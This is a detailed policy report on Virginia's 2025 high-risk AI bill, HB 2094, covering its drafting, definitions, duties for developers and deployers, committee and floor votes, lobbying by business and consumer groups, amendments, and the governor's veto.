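# Virginia's High-Risk AI Bill, HB 2094: Its Passage Through the 2025 General Assembly and the Lobbying Around It

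## Where the bill came from and what it first proposed

House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, would have regulated the use of AI in decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It passed both chambers of Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly, by narrow margins in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, and the veto stood when legislators reconvened on 2 April.

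The concern behind the bill is that software that scores or ranks people can treat some groups worse than others without anyone intending it. Palissery (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Virginia's legislators, collected cases of algorithms that choose job candidates, set car insurance rates and reject health insurance claims without a physician's review. A machine-learning model picks up whatever patterns its training examples contain. Palissery describes a skin-cancer detector that came to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because the photographs of malignant growths typically included one. In lending, the misleading cue may be a zip code, because a model that never sees an applicant's race can still sort by race where neighborhoods are segregated. The report's cases establish that such harm happens, but not how often. In one Virginia example, however,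 a validation study of the state's pretrial risk assessment tool found no racially discriminatory outcomes.

Much of this discrimination is already illegal. A law on high-risk AI adds a duty to look for it beforehand, keep records, and tell the people affected. Colorado passed the first such state law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, and it was the closest model for Virginia's bill. As Palissery summarizes it, the law requires companies that build or use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination. Builders must document their systems, and companies that use them must assess them every year, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal to a human. Early in 2025, MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* counted 17 bills in 10 states that followed Colorado's law or a similar Connecticut bill.

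### A year in the technology commission

Virginia's version was developed in the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a permanent body of delegates and senators that studies technology policy. It began with the Artificial Intelligence Developer Act, which Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat and JCOTS member, had filed in January 2024. The original text, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), covered high-risk systems, generative AI (which produces text and images), search engines and social media platforms. On 5 February 2024 a House committee replaced it with a substitute version of *House Bill No. 747* (2024), which kept only the duties on high-risk systems. The committee then held the bill over to 2025, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's bill history. The bill advanced no further, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service,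 lists it as left in committee on 18 November 2024.

HB 2094 was formally a new bill, but HB 747 was its direct predecessor. The Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024) lists the draft that Maldonado brought to its December meeting as "formerly HB 747". HB 2094 kept the earlier bill's penalties, the Attorney General's sole authority to enforce and most of the wording on risk management unchanged. It also kept a definition of "social media platform", although none of its provisions used the term.

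Palissery's report, which JCOTS published in November 2024, offered legislators four options. They could write the state government's existing AI policy into law, set up an advisory committee, regulate AI in both private and public bodies, or require companies to get consumers' consent before using their data. On regulation, the report pointed to HB 747 and Senator Lashrecse Aird's companion bill on government agencies. It suggested a risk-based approach that would leave spell-checkers unregulated and require human oversight of algorithms that decide, for example, who receives public benefits, but it did not endorse any particular text. It also cited an official estimate that enforcing HB 747 would take four staff in the Attorney General's office, at $559,708 a year.

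Maldonado later said that the drafting had taken "over a year" and involved "tens and tens of stakeholders" (Andrews, *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*). The public part of that work took place in five meetings of the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) subcommittee on AI between July and December 2024. In early September, Maldonado described the bill as "industry agnostic" (JCOTS, *Meeting Summary*, 2024), and the chair, Senator Adam Ebbin, told staff to draft language merging it with Aird's bill, though the two stayed separate. Two weeks later, several stakeholders objected that companies often cannot tell whether the software they buy contains AI, and that keeping an inventory of it all would be a burden.

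In October Maldonado told the subcommittee that the next draft would contain a presumption in favor of companies that comply, a chance to correct violations before paying a penalty, external audits, and some protection for small businesses. The bill Maldonado filed included the first two. It contained no general requirement for external audits and no exemption for small businesses, though a company's size counted in judging its risk program and in deciding whether to let it correct a violation.

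JCOTS endorsed the draft on 3 December, but only "in concept", because Maldonado was still changing it in response to comments. The commission's annual report records no vote on a finished text. Maldonado filed the bill five weeks after the endorsement.

### Which systems the filed text covered

As filed on 7 January 2025, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) centered on high-risk AI systems, which it defined as those "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms: employment, education, financial and lending services, housing, health care, insurance, legal services, and release from incarceration or supervision, such as parole.

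Two other definitions narrowed the reach of that list. The bill regulated any "person" doing business in Virginia, but its definition of "person" excluded governments, so a state parole board that used an AI system would have had no duties under it. The definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in a "commercial or employment context", although employment was on the list. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* read the same definition in the later text as excluding employees. The wording leaves unclear whether it also excluded job applicants, the people a hiring algorithm sorts.

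The hardest limit lay in "substantial factor". An AI output counted as one only if three conditions held together:

1. It was the principal basis for the decision.
2. It was capable of altering the outcome.
3. An AI system generated it.

The bill defined "principal basis" as use of the output without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". If a bank's model recommends refusing a mortgage and the software sends the refusal by itself, the output is the principal basis. If a loan officer approves the refusal without reading the file, it probably still is. But if the officer weighs the score against the rest of the file and then refuses, the output is not the principal basis, even if the score was decisive. Colorado's test is much easier to meet. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, an output there need only assist in making the decision and be capable of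 altering it. Virginia's bill did not define "meaningful consideration", and coverage depended on what a system was intended for, so a software maker would have had to judge in advance how closely its customers' staff would look at the results.

The filed bill also excluded systems meant for a narrow procedural task, for improving work a human had already finished, for detecting patterns in past decisions, or for preparing an assessment. It excluded eighteen kinds of technology by name. Most were uncontroversial, such as calculators, spam filters and web hosting, but the last was any system that answers consumers' questions in natural language under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, which describes most chatbots.

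Some of this narrowing happened before the bill reached the legislature. Waller and Austin, lawyers at the firm Woods Rogers, described a working draft from the JCOTS stage that created only a rebuttable presumption that the named technologies were not high-risk. The filed text made the exclusion absolute. The draft also did not exclude pattern-detecting systems meant to replace or influence a human assessment without sufficient review. That condition and a duty to summarize the types of data used in training were both gone by January.

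The bill addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people because of race, age, disability, sex, religion or another protected trait. The word "unlawful" tied the bill to existing discrimination law. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and the widening of an applicant pool to increase diversity.

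### Four roles and their duties

HB 2094 as filed divided businesses into developers, deployers, integrators and distributors. A developer builds or substantially modifies a high-risk system and supplies it to others. Before supplying a system, the developer had to provide a statement of its intended uses and documentation of its limits, its known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, how the developer had tested it and checked the training data for bias, and how to use and monitor it. These documents had to enable the customer to carry out its own assessment, and the developer had 90 days to update them after a substantial modification. The bill protected trade secrets. Developers of high-risk systems that generate images, audio or video also had to mark the output as synthetic, with exceptions for art and satire.

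The bill placed the heaviest duties on deployers, the businesses that use such systems to make decisions. They had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination and run a risk management program at least as strict as a recognized framework. They also had to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and again within 90 days of a significant update. The written assessment covered the system's purpose, data, outputs, performance measures and discrimination risks, along with the steps taken against those risks, and deployers had to keep it for three years. Colorado requires an assessment every year, even if the system has not changed.

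The bill would have required deployers to tell consumers that they were dealing with a high-risk system no later than the first interaction. After an adverse decision, such as a refused loan, the deployer would have had to give the main reasons, how much the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. It would also have had to let the consumer correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review "if technically feasible".

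Integrators, who build someone else's AI system into a software product, had to adopt an acceptable use policy, identify the system and its developer to the deployer, and disclose any retraining. Waller and Austin noted that neither Colorado's law nor the European Union's AI Act has such a role. The role at least partly addressed the September complaint about AI hidden inside purchased software. Waller and Austin did not list distributors, who put AI systems on the market without having developed them, among the roles in the working draft. The filed bill required distributors to use reasonable care and to withdraw, disable or recall a system immediately if they had reason to think it broke the rules.

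The bill gave companies two presumptions. A system that conformed to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework was presumed to meet the bill's related requirements for developers and deployers. A deployer that complied with its section of the bill also got a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, meaning a court would assume so unless the Attorney General showed otherwise. The first presumption could help a deployer qualify for the second, because following a framework counted toward compliance. It is hard to say how much a company would have had to prove. Palissery describes the NIST framework as a flexible set of guidelines with no templates for implementation, so "conformity" with it is a loose test.

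The bill made exceptions for several industries. Insurers supervised by the state regulator were exempt if that regulator could examine them for unfair discrimination. Banks and credit unions were treated as complying if their examiners applied equivalent rules. Health care providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA were exempt for administrative uses and for AI recommendations that required a clinician to put them into effect. Another clause, carried over from HB 747, protected a company's ability to "provide a product or service specifically requested by a consumer", which could be read to cover a loan application. A company claiming an exemption had to prove that it applied.

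### Enforcement

Under the bill as filed, only the Attorney General could enforce it, and people harmed by a violation could not sue under it. The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation plus legal costs, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if the violation was willful. Colorado's maximum is $20,000, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Each violation counted separately, but the text did not settle whether a biased system's rejection of a thousand applicants was one violation or a thousand. At these amounts, the count would determine whether the fine was significant to a large company.

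Before suing, the Attorney General had to consult the company on whether it could fix the violation, and could then choose to offer it 45 days to do so, based on factors such as the number of violations and the likelihood of public injury. A company that found a problem through its own adversarial testing, fixed it within 45 days, reported it and otherwise complied had a defense in court. The act was to take effect on 1 July 2026.

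### How a bill moves through the General Assembly

Virginia calls the legislator who sponsors a bill its patron. The bill goes first to a committee of the patron's chamber, which can amend it, hold it, or replace the whole text with a substitute, as happened to HB 747. After a floor vote, it goes through the same steps in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree before the final version, the enrolled bill, goes to the governor. The 2025 session left little time for these steps, as it opened on 8 January and was due to close on 22 February, according to the law blog Byte Back.

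Democrats held both chambers in 2025, with 51 of the 100 seats in the House of Delegates and 21 of the 40 in the Senate, but Governor Youngkin is a Republican. Andrews reported that he had until 24 March to sign the bill, veto it or send it back with proposed amendments. Legislators would take up any veto or amendments on 2 April. A simple majority in each chamber can accept a governor's amendments, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present in each, or 67 delegates and 27 senators at full attendance.

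## Narrow votes in the House and Senate

HB 2094 went through a subcommittee, four committees and three floor votes between 27 January and 20 February 2025. Nearly every vote followed party lines, and the Democrats' majorities were small, so they could lose few of their own members' votes. The tallies below come from *HB2094* (2025), the Virginia Public Access Project's (VPAP's) dated history of the bill.

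| Date | Body | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | House Communications subcommittee | 6–4 | Recommended the bill with a substitute |
| 27 January | House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee | 12–10 | Sent a substitute to Appropriations |
| 31 January | House Appropriations Committee | 12–10 | Sent its own substitute to the floor |
| 4 February | House of Delegates | 51–47 | Passed the Appropriations text with Maldonado's amendments |
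| 12 February | Senate General Laws and Technology Committee | 9–3, 3 abstaining | Sent a new substitute to Finance |
| 14 February | Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee | 9–4 | Sent the bill to the floor |
| 19 February | Senate | 21–19 | Passed the Senate substitute |
| 20 February | House of Delegates | 52–46 | Accepted the Senate substitute |

### Two votes on 27 January

The bill went first to the Communications subcommittee, which Delegate Jackie Glass chaired. Six Democrats voted for it and four Republicans voted against, according to Open States' *Vote on HB 2094* (2025). Maldonado and Irene Shin, the bill's chief co-patron, were among the six. The full technology committee voted the same day, and Open States again records every Democrat voting yes and every Republican no. No Republican sponsored the bill, and all 20 co-patrons listed in FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial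 intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) were House Democrats.

Most organizations that sent written comments were trade associations or free-market groups. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 01/27/2025 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2025) includes comments from TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, and the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents the payments industry. The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit, was the only organization on the page to support HB 2094, and it praised the bill's "strong protections against discrimination".

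The Business Software Alliance (2025), the trade association for makers of business software, wrote to legislators on 24 January and to the Appropriations Committee on 28 January, then sent a third letter on 12 February, the day of the Senate hearing. It was probably asking for changes rather than opposing regulation outright, since it later described the bill as "focused on the right set of issues".

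Neither the Virginia Chamber of Commerce nor the Northern Virginia Technology Council has an entry among the House comments. This is weak evidence about either group's position, because groups also lobby legislators in person.

### Was existing law enough?

In January, opponents mainly argued that the law already forbids discrimination, whether by a person or a program. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, called any algorithmic discrimination "already flatly illegal" under state and federal civil rights law. Adam Thierer is a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government. He cited Virginia's statutes on employment, housing, public accommodations and unfair business practices, and proposed amending any that failed to cover algorithms.

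The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made the argument more cautiously in a letter to Glass. It called Maldonado's goal "laudable" but wanted legislators to rely on existing law first and write new rules only to fill gaps. It said it knew of nobody who had worked out where Virginia law already applied and where the gaps were.

The bill's wording supports part of this argument. The filed text counted only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact as algorithmic discrimination, and the substitute published by the Virginia General Assembly, which the technology committee adopted on 27 January, kept the word. HB 2094 would therefore not have outlawed any new kind of discrimination. It would have added procedural duties, such as impact assessments and notices, and new liability for failing to meet them. A deployer that skipped its impact assessment would have broken the act even if its system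 had treated everyone lawfully.

The duties were not necessarily redundant, because discrimination law mostly works after the harm and usually depends on someone suspecting the harm and complaining. A tenant rejected by a screening program may not know that a program was involved, and cannot see how it scored other people. The bill's notices and records would have supplied some of that information. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress argued, according to Andrews, that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the person who signs off on its decision. January offered this as a reason to treat discrimination the same way online and offline, but it is also a reason to require records of how a system was tested and used.

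HB 2094 overlapped considerably with existing law in some fields. The Electronic Transactions Association noted that the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already governs AI-assisted lending. That act entitles refused applicants to the reasons for the refusal, which HB 2094 would also have required. The association wanted financial services removed from the bill's list of consequential decisions. It also argued that the bill would burden harmless uses of AI, such as sorting expenses for tax purposes and connecting people with financial experts. These examples were weaker, because neither appears to be a decision with a material legal effect on someone's access to a loan.

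The Chamber reasonably asked for a field-by-field comparison of the bill with existing statutes, which would have settled much of this. JCOTS had spent half a year on the subject, but its published report set out broad policy options. The Chamber also warned that the bill would conflict with Virginia law, but it did not name a statute that the bill would contradict.

### Small firms, paperwork and Europe

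The Chamber's other main concern was small business. It cited its own finding that 98% of small businesses use tools that are "in some way AI-enabled", and complained that the bill gave too little protection from liability to those acting in good faith. The 98% figure includes businesses using any software with some AI in it, so it does not measure how many the bill would have reached. HB 2094 covered only systems intended to make consequential decisions with little or no human consideration. A shop owner who reads and weighs job applications ranked by a hiring program would probably not have been covered.

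A small firm that let the program decide would have had the same basic duties as a large one. The presumption of reasonable care would have given it some protection, but only after it completed the paperwork, which the Chamber expected small firms to struggle with.

Nobody produced a usable estimate of compliance costs. Two days after the hearing, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy's *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025) put the annual cost at $10,000 to $500,000 for a small business and potentially more than $10 million for a large corporation. The press release gives no source or method for the figures, and the top of the small-business range is 50 times the bottom. It also warned of "devastating consequences" for Virginia's data centers, which it said accounted for 74,000 jobs. The bill did not regulate data centers, and the technology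 committee's text explicitly excluded data storage, networking and web hosting.

Thierer objected more broadly that the bill copied the European Union, though its closest model was Colorado's law. Thierer argued that the EU had crippled its own technology industry by regulating before any harm occurred, and testified as evidence that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and two were European. The EU's AI Act cannot explain that gap, because none of its obligations applied yet on the day of the hearing. Thierer also blamed Europe's privacy law, which has been in effect since 2018, but a count of companies does not separate that law's effect from other differences between the two economies.

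Several of the testimony's claims about the bill do not match its text. Thierer wrote that companies would have to wait for officials to interpret the bill's terms in a "highly politicized permitting process", but HB 2094 required no permit, and companies would have written and kept their own assessments. Thierer also described the approach as "guilty until proven innocent", although the bill presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it complied with the requirements.

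The complaint about vague terms was stronger, since the bill's coverage depended on the undefined phrase "meaningful consideration".

Thierer preferred two narrower bills from the same session, one on AI fraud and one on labeling AI-generated content. Neither has much to do with biased hiring or lending systems. He also suggested Utah's program, in which companies and the state test new AI applications together. That was at least a broad alternative to HB 2094.

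Thierer and the Chamber also warned that Virginia would add to a patchwork of differing state laws. The bill that passed partly addressed this concern. A company could reuse an assessment completed for an equivalent law in another state, as a spokesperson named Jaisimha pointed out in *Victory in Virginia*, the Transparency Coalition's article on the bill's passage. That would have saved duplicate paperwork, but a company operating in both Colorado and Virginia would still have had to apply two different tests to decide which systems were high-risk.

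Unlike the other critics, Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, objected to the clause that excluded efforts to widen an applicant pool for diversity from the definition of algorithmic discrimination. He said it would write illegal discrimination into the law. But the clause only limited what counted as a violation of HB 2094, and a diversity program that broke civil rights law would still have been illegal.

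### The cost to the state

The technology committee sent the bill to Appropriations, which handles bills that cost the state money. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), published on 6 February, estimated that the Attorney General's office would need at least two more lawyers and a senior paralegal or investigator, at $425,475 a year. Thierer had cited the same amount from an earlier statement on 27 January, so the estimate did not change as the House rewrote the bill. It was about a quarter lower than the estimate for HB 747, which had assumed four staff.

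The spending would have begun in fiscal year 2027, which starts on 1 July 2026, the day the act was to take effect. Legislators could therefore pass the bill without amending the current two-year budget, though a later budget would have had to fund the posts. The statement includes no figures for penalty income or costs to businesses, which is consistent with Thierer's complaint that no state agency had studied the bill's wider economic effects.

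Thierer predicted that the state would end up hiring "far more bureaucrats". That is possible, since the Attorney General's office said three was the minimum. But three people could not have checked every company in Virginia that uses AI to make important decisions, so enforcement with a staff that size would have been selective.

### The House floor

Appropriations approved the bill on 31 January, again by 12–10, and replaced the technology committee's text with its own. The House could adopt only one of the two full substitutes, so on Monday 3 February it rejected the technology committee's version and accepted the one from Appropriations. It also added amendments from Maldonado.

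The House passed this version the next day by 51–47. FastDemocracy lists all 51 Democrats, including Speaker Don Scott, in favor and 47 Republicans against. It does not name the two delegates who did not vote, but comparing its list with an Open States roll call on another bill shows that they were the Republicans Barry Knight and Danny Marshall. If two Democrats had voted no, the vote would have tied 49–49 and the bill would have failed.

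### The Senate hearing on 12 February

The bill briefly drew support from both parties in the Senate. On 12 February, the Senate's General Laws and Technology Committee adopted another substitute and approved the bill 9–3, with three abstentions. According to the roll call at Open States, Republicans Bryce Reeves and Christie New Craig voted yes, while Democrats Mamie Locke and Aaron Rouse and Republican Chris Head abstained.

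Maldonado presented the text to the committee as a compromise, saying that every stakeholder who had approached the senators "got something out of this bill" and had also failed to get something into it. Andrews reported that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia then told the committee they supported the amended version. This was the first business support for the bill in the published accounts, and it shows that the amendments had satisfied at least some companies. It is weak evidence of wider business support, because telecommunications companies had less at stake than lenders or makers of hiring software. The January substitute had already excluded networking and robocall filtering by name.

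Some on the other side were also dissatisfied with the compromise. The consumer advocacy group Consumer Reports (2025) had written to the committee the day before to oppose the bill unless legislators strengthened it. Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, which still supported the bill, thought it might put too many obligations on deployers and too few on developers, but considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice. Maldonado told colleagues that month that further changes were possible.

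The Republican support ended two days later, on 14 February, when the Finance and Appropriations Committee voted 9–4 for the bill. Open States recorded nine Democrats in favor and four Republicans against. Reeves now voted against the bill, and Locke voted for it. One Democrat, Scott Surovell, and one Republican did not vote. The roll calls do not record reasons, so it is unclear whether Reeves had changed position or had only wanted to move the bill out of the first committee.

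### Passage on 19 and 20 February

The bill reached the Senate floor on 17 February. Senators voted 39–0 that day to skip one of the readings that Virginia's constitution requires, a procedural vote that doesn't show whether they supported the bill. They then postponed the bill that day and again on 18 February, for reasons the official history doesn't record. At the time, senators also had a letter from consumer privacy groups, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), that asked them to oppose the bill unless they amended it.

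On 19 February the Senate adopted the General Laws and Technology substitute without further changes and passed the bill 21–19. All 21 Democrats voted yes and all 19 Republicans voted no. The five senators who had crossed over or abstained on 12 February voted with their parties. A single Democratic defection would have produced a tie. In a letter dated the same day, before the House had agreed to the final text, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Youngkin to veto the bill.

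The House accepted the Senate's version 52–46 on 20 February. The extra vote came from N. Baxter Ennis, a Republican who had voted no on 4 February and was the only Republican in either chamber to support the bill in a final floor vote. The roll call does not record a reason for the switch. The bill would have passed without Ennis's vote. Knight and Marshall again did not vote.

The Senate passed the bill on 19 February, according to the legislative history and WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025). Some accounts, including Andrews's article and Digital Policy Alert's *Act on the development, deployment and use of high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), give the date as 20 February. They appear to have merged the Senate's vote with the House's vote on that day. Andrews also gives the House margin as 51–47, which was the vote on the House's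 own version; the text that went to Youngkin passed the House by 52–46.

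## What the amendments changed, and why consumer advocates opposed the result

Three committees replaced the text of HB 2094 in turn, and Maldonado amended one of the replacements on the House floor. The enrolled bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), kept the filed bill's test for a high-risk system but applied to fewer decisions and fewer kinds of business. It also placed greater demands on developers and required fuller notices to consumers.

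The House rejected the technology committee's substitute of 27 January, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), a public history of the bill. Most of the substitute's changes are still in the enrolled bill, so the later drafts evidently built on it. In the table, "by 12 February" marks a change that is absent from the 27 January text but is in the Senate committee's text of 12 February, so either chamber could have made it.

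| Provision | Filed text | Enrolled text | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses with duties | Developers, deployers, integrators, distributors | Developers and deployers | Distributors: 27 January. Integrators: before the House vote of 4 February |
| Consequential decisions | Provision or denial of a service, or its cost or terms | Provision or denial only | 27 January |
| Work | "Employment" | "Access to employment" | 27 January |
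| Banks | Exempt if equally strict rules applied | Looser test; mortgage lenders and service providers added | 27 January; service providers by 12 February |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Always | Only if the decision used data beyond what the consumer supplied | By 12 February |
| Developers' duty of care | None stated | Reasonable care | 27 January |
| Assessment of a significant update | Within 90 days after release | Before using it for a consequential decision | 27 January, reworded by 12 February |
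| Exemptions | No rule on reading them | Courts to read them narrowly | 27 January |

### Fewer decisions, businesses and explanations

The technology committee made the largest cut in coverage by deleting the phrase "the cost or terms." The bill that the General Assembly published in early January had applied to decisions about the cost or terms of a loan, a home or another listed service, as well as to decisions about whether a consumer got it. After the deletion, a lender whose software refused a loan would still have had duties under the act, but one whose software approved the loan at a higher interest rate generally would not.

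The committee also changed "employment" to "access to employment", which, read literally, still covered hiring but no longer covered promotion, pay or dismissal. The change probably removed less protection than it appears to, because the definition of "consumer" had always excluded people acting in an employment context. The new phrase may even have helped job applicants, since the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins took it as a sign that the act covered them despite that exclusion.

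Distributors were dropped from the bill on 27 January, and integrators slightly later. The technology committee's text required integrators to pass the developer's documents on to deployers, but MultiState reported in the week of the House vote that later versions had removed integrators. This spared software companies some paperwork but left unsolved the problem of AI hidden inside purchased software. Under the enrolled bill, developers had to give documents to deployers and to other developers. A company that put an outside scoring model into its product without substantially modifying it was probably neither a deployer nor a developer, so nothing clearly required it to pass the documents on.

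The amendments widened several exemptions. The technology committee excluded autonomous vehicle technology and exempted anyone who "facilitates or engages in the provision of telehealth services". Other health care providers were exempt only for particular uses of AI, but the telehealth clause seems to have no such limit. Read literally, it would exempt a telehealth company even when it used AI to choose its staff. By 12 February the bill also defined facial recognition to exclude checks on a known person's identity. Because the act already excluded anti-fraud technology that did not use facial recognition, this definition exempted fraud checks that compare a customer's photograph with an identity document.

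The bank exemption changed most. The filed text treated a bank as complying only if its regulator's rules were "substantially equivalent to, and at least as stringent as" the act and required regular audits for discrimination. The technology committee dropped both conditions and extended the exemption to mortgage lenders and savings institutions. The amended sentence is incomplete. It refers to regulators' guidance on high-risk AI "and such guidance or regulations", then stops where the filed text listed the conditions. This looks like a drafting error, but it remained in the bill through every later stage. A bank could have argued that any published guidance, however weak, was enough if it covered high-risk AI.

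By 12 February the bank exemption also covered service providers, and the insurer exemption covered systems that other companies developed for insurers. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for: HB2094* shows that the Electronic Transactions Association had told the Appropriations Committee it opposed the bill. Some payment companies that work for banks would have benefited from the change to the bank exemption, but the texts don't show who asked for it.

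The amendments also narrowed consumers' right to an explanation. Until at least 27 January, the bill required deployers to give reasons for every adverse decision. The Senate draft of 12 February required reasons only when the decision relied on personal data "beyond information that the consumer provided directly". The same limit applied to the rights to correct wrong data and to appeal. It makes some sense for corrections, since people can check what they wrote on a form themselves. But that is a poor reason to withhold an explanation, because applicants still don't know how the program weighed their answers.

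On 27 January, the technology committee widened the bill's secrecy protections to let companies withhold "information that could create a security risk" and other confidential or proprietary information. By 12 February, the bill required the confidential information to be "protected under state or federal law", which was close to what the filed bill had allowed. The security exception had no comparable limit. A company that withheld information had to say so and give its basis.

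One deletion hurt small businesses. The filed bill said that a deployer's risk management program should be reasonable given the deployer's size and complexity and the cost of running the program. That clause was gone by 27 January, while business groups were complaining about the burden on small firms. In exchange, the program no longer had to be at least as strict as a recognized framework, only "reasonable considering" one. The trade loosened the standard for everyone but removed the provision that most clearly allowed a small firm to do less. The Attorney General would still consider a company's size when deciding whether to let it correct a violation. By 12 February, companies of any size had also gained a broader defense, which covered violations they found by any means and then fixed, not only those they found through adversarial testing.

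### What the amendments strengthened

The filed bill required developers to supply documents but did not impose a general duty of care on them. The technology committee added that duty, along with a presumption that developers had met it if they complied with the other requirements in the same section. By 12 February, the duty covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses", so the maker of a hiring tool would not have been responsible for a customer who used it to screen tenants.

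A small change to the definition of "developer" may have mattered more. In January, the term meant a business whose system was "provided to consumers". Companies that make hiring or lending software usually sell it to other businesses, so a literal reading would have excluded many of the companies the bill was about. In the Senate text, the phrase became "deployers or consumers", which included those companies.

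The rule on updates also became stricter, because a deployer could no longer use a significantly updated system for up to 90 days before assessing it. Both January texts had defined "significant update", but the enrolled bill did not, so companies would have had to judge which updates counted.

Consumers would have received more information at the start. The notice had to describe the personal traits the system measured, how it measured them, why they were relevant, and what people and software each contributed to the decision. Impact assessments had to analyze the system's validity and reliability, or roughly whether a score measures what it is supposed to and does so consistently.

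The enrolled bill also required courts to read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly. This could have been important because some exemptions were loosely worded. For example, a lender would have found it harder to rely on the exemption for services that a consumer requests. Another new clause preserved existing legal claims, so a company could not have answered an ordinary discrimination suit by showing that it had complied with the act.

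Some of the strongest protections lasted only a few days or weeks. Under the bill's 27 January text, a deployer could claim the presumption of reasonable care only if an independent auditor from the Attorney General's list had examined the system for bias. The notice to consumers had to link to a plain description of the system's logic and to the results of its latest impact assessment. Deployers had three business days to send a consumer the decision. The Senate text contained neither the audit requirement nor the link requirement, and replaced the three-day limit with "without undue delay".

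The audit resembled what Maldonado had described to the JCOTS subcommittee in October, but the clause was awkward because the developer had to hire the auditor, while the deployer needed the result.

The amendments also reduced developers' duties on training data. The filed bill required developers to describe how they had examined their data sources for bias. The technology committee's version required only a "high level summary". The enrolled bill had no specific requirement about training data, though developers still had to describe how they had evaluated the system for discrimination.

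### A landlord's score under both texts

Suppose a landlord uses a screening program sold by its maker to decide rental applications automatically. Ana gets a middling score and is approved, but she has to pay a deposit of two months' rent, while other tenants pay one. Ben gets a low score and is rejected. Nobody in the landlord's office looks at either file.

Under the January text, both counted as consequential decisions, because a deposit is one of the terms of housing. The landlord would have had to give Ana and Ben the main reasons for the decisions, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal.

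Under the enrolled text, the landlord would probably not have owed Ana an explanation, because she did get the housing. An applicant who could not afford the deposit might have argued that it amounted to a denial. The act would still have helped Ana a little. Because the program also refused applicants, the landlord would have had to assess it for discrimination and tell her at the start that it was in use. The act would not have applied to a program built only to set deposits.

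The landlord's rejection of Ben's application was still a consequential decision. The landlord had to give Ben reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal if the program used a credit report or eviction records, but not if it scored only the income, job and address he had typed into the form.

Suppose the maker sells the program as an aid, and a manager reads each score alongside the applicant's references and pay slips. The score is no longer the principal basis for the decision, so neither the original nor the amended text would have given Ana or Ben anything, even if the score changed the outcome. A landlord could have avoided the act's duties by buying such a program and having a manager review its results. Some landlords might have introduced real review for that reason, which would have been a benefit, but others might only have had a manager glance at the scores.

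### "Oppose unless amended"

Consumer Reports, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America supported the bill's aim but opposed its text. Consumer Reports put its objections in writing before the Senate committee adopted its substitute. On 16 February, the other two groups sent senators a joint letter, *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (EPIC, 2025), which asked for eight changes. The Senate passed the bill three days later without making any of them.

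All three groups wanted tighter definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor". After the vote, EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) argued that companies would simply decide that the act did not apply to them. It said this had already happened in New York City under Local Law 144, a law on AI hiring tools with similar definitions. The landlord example supports the objection, because the landlord's duties depend on its own judgment about human review. EPIC quoted only the part of the "high-risk" definition that covers systems that decide autonomously, and left out the part on systems that are a "substantial factor" in a decision. This omission matters little, because an output counted as a substantial factor only if no human gave it meaningful consideration.

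Most of the provisions advocates attacked were in the bill from the start. These included the "substantial factor" test, the exclusion of people acting in an employment context, the insurer exemption, the presumption for deployers, and the lack of any right for consumers to sue. The filed text also let a company refuse an appeal that was not in the consumer's "best interest". It gave delays that endanger life as an example, but it did not limit the exception to emergencies or say who should decide.

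The amendments added the security exception, the telehealth exemption, looser rules for banks and the presumption in developers' favor. These changes strengthened the consumer advocates' case, but reversing all of them would not have resolved their main objections.

Consumer Reports also wanted the bill to make developers test for disparate impact, which is when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, and to ban the sale of products that caused such an impact without justification. No version included either measure. The 27 January text came closest by requiring deployers to keep the raw data from any disparate impact testing. The Senate text instead refers to data on "performance and known limitations". HB 2094 mostly regulated the precautions that companies take rather than the effects of AI systems on different groups.

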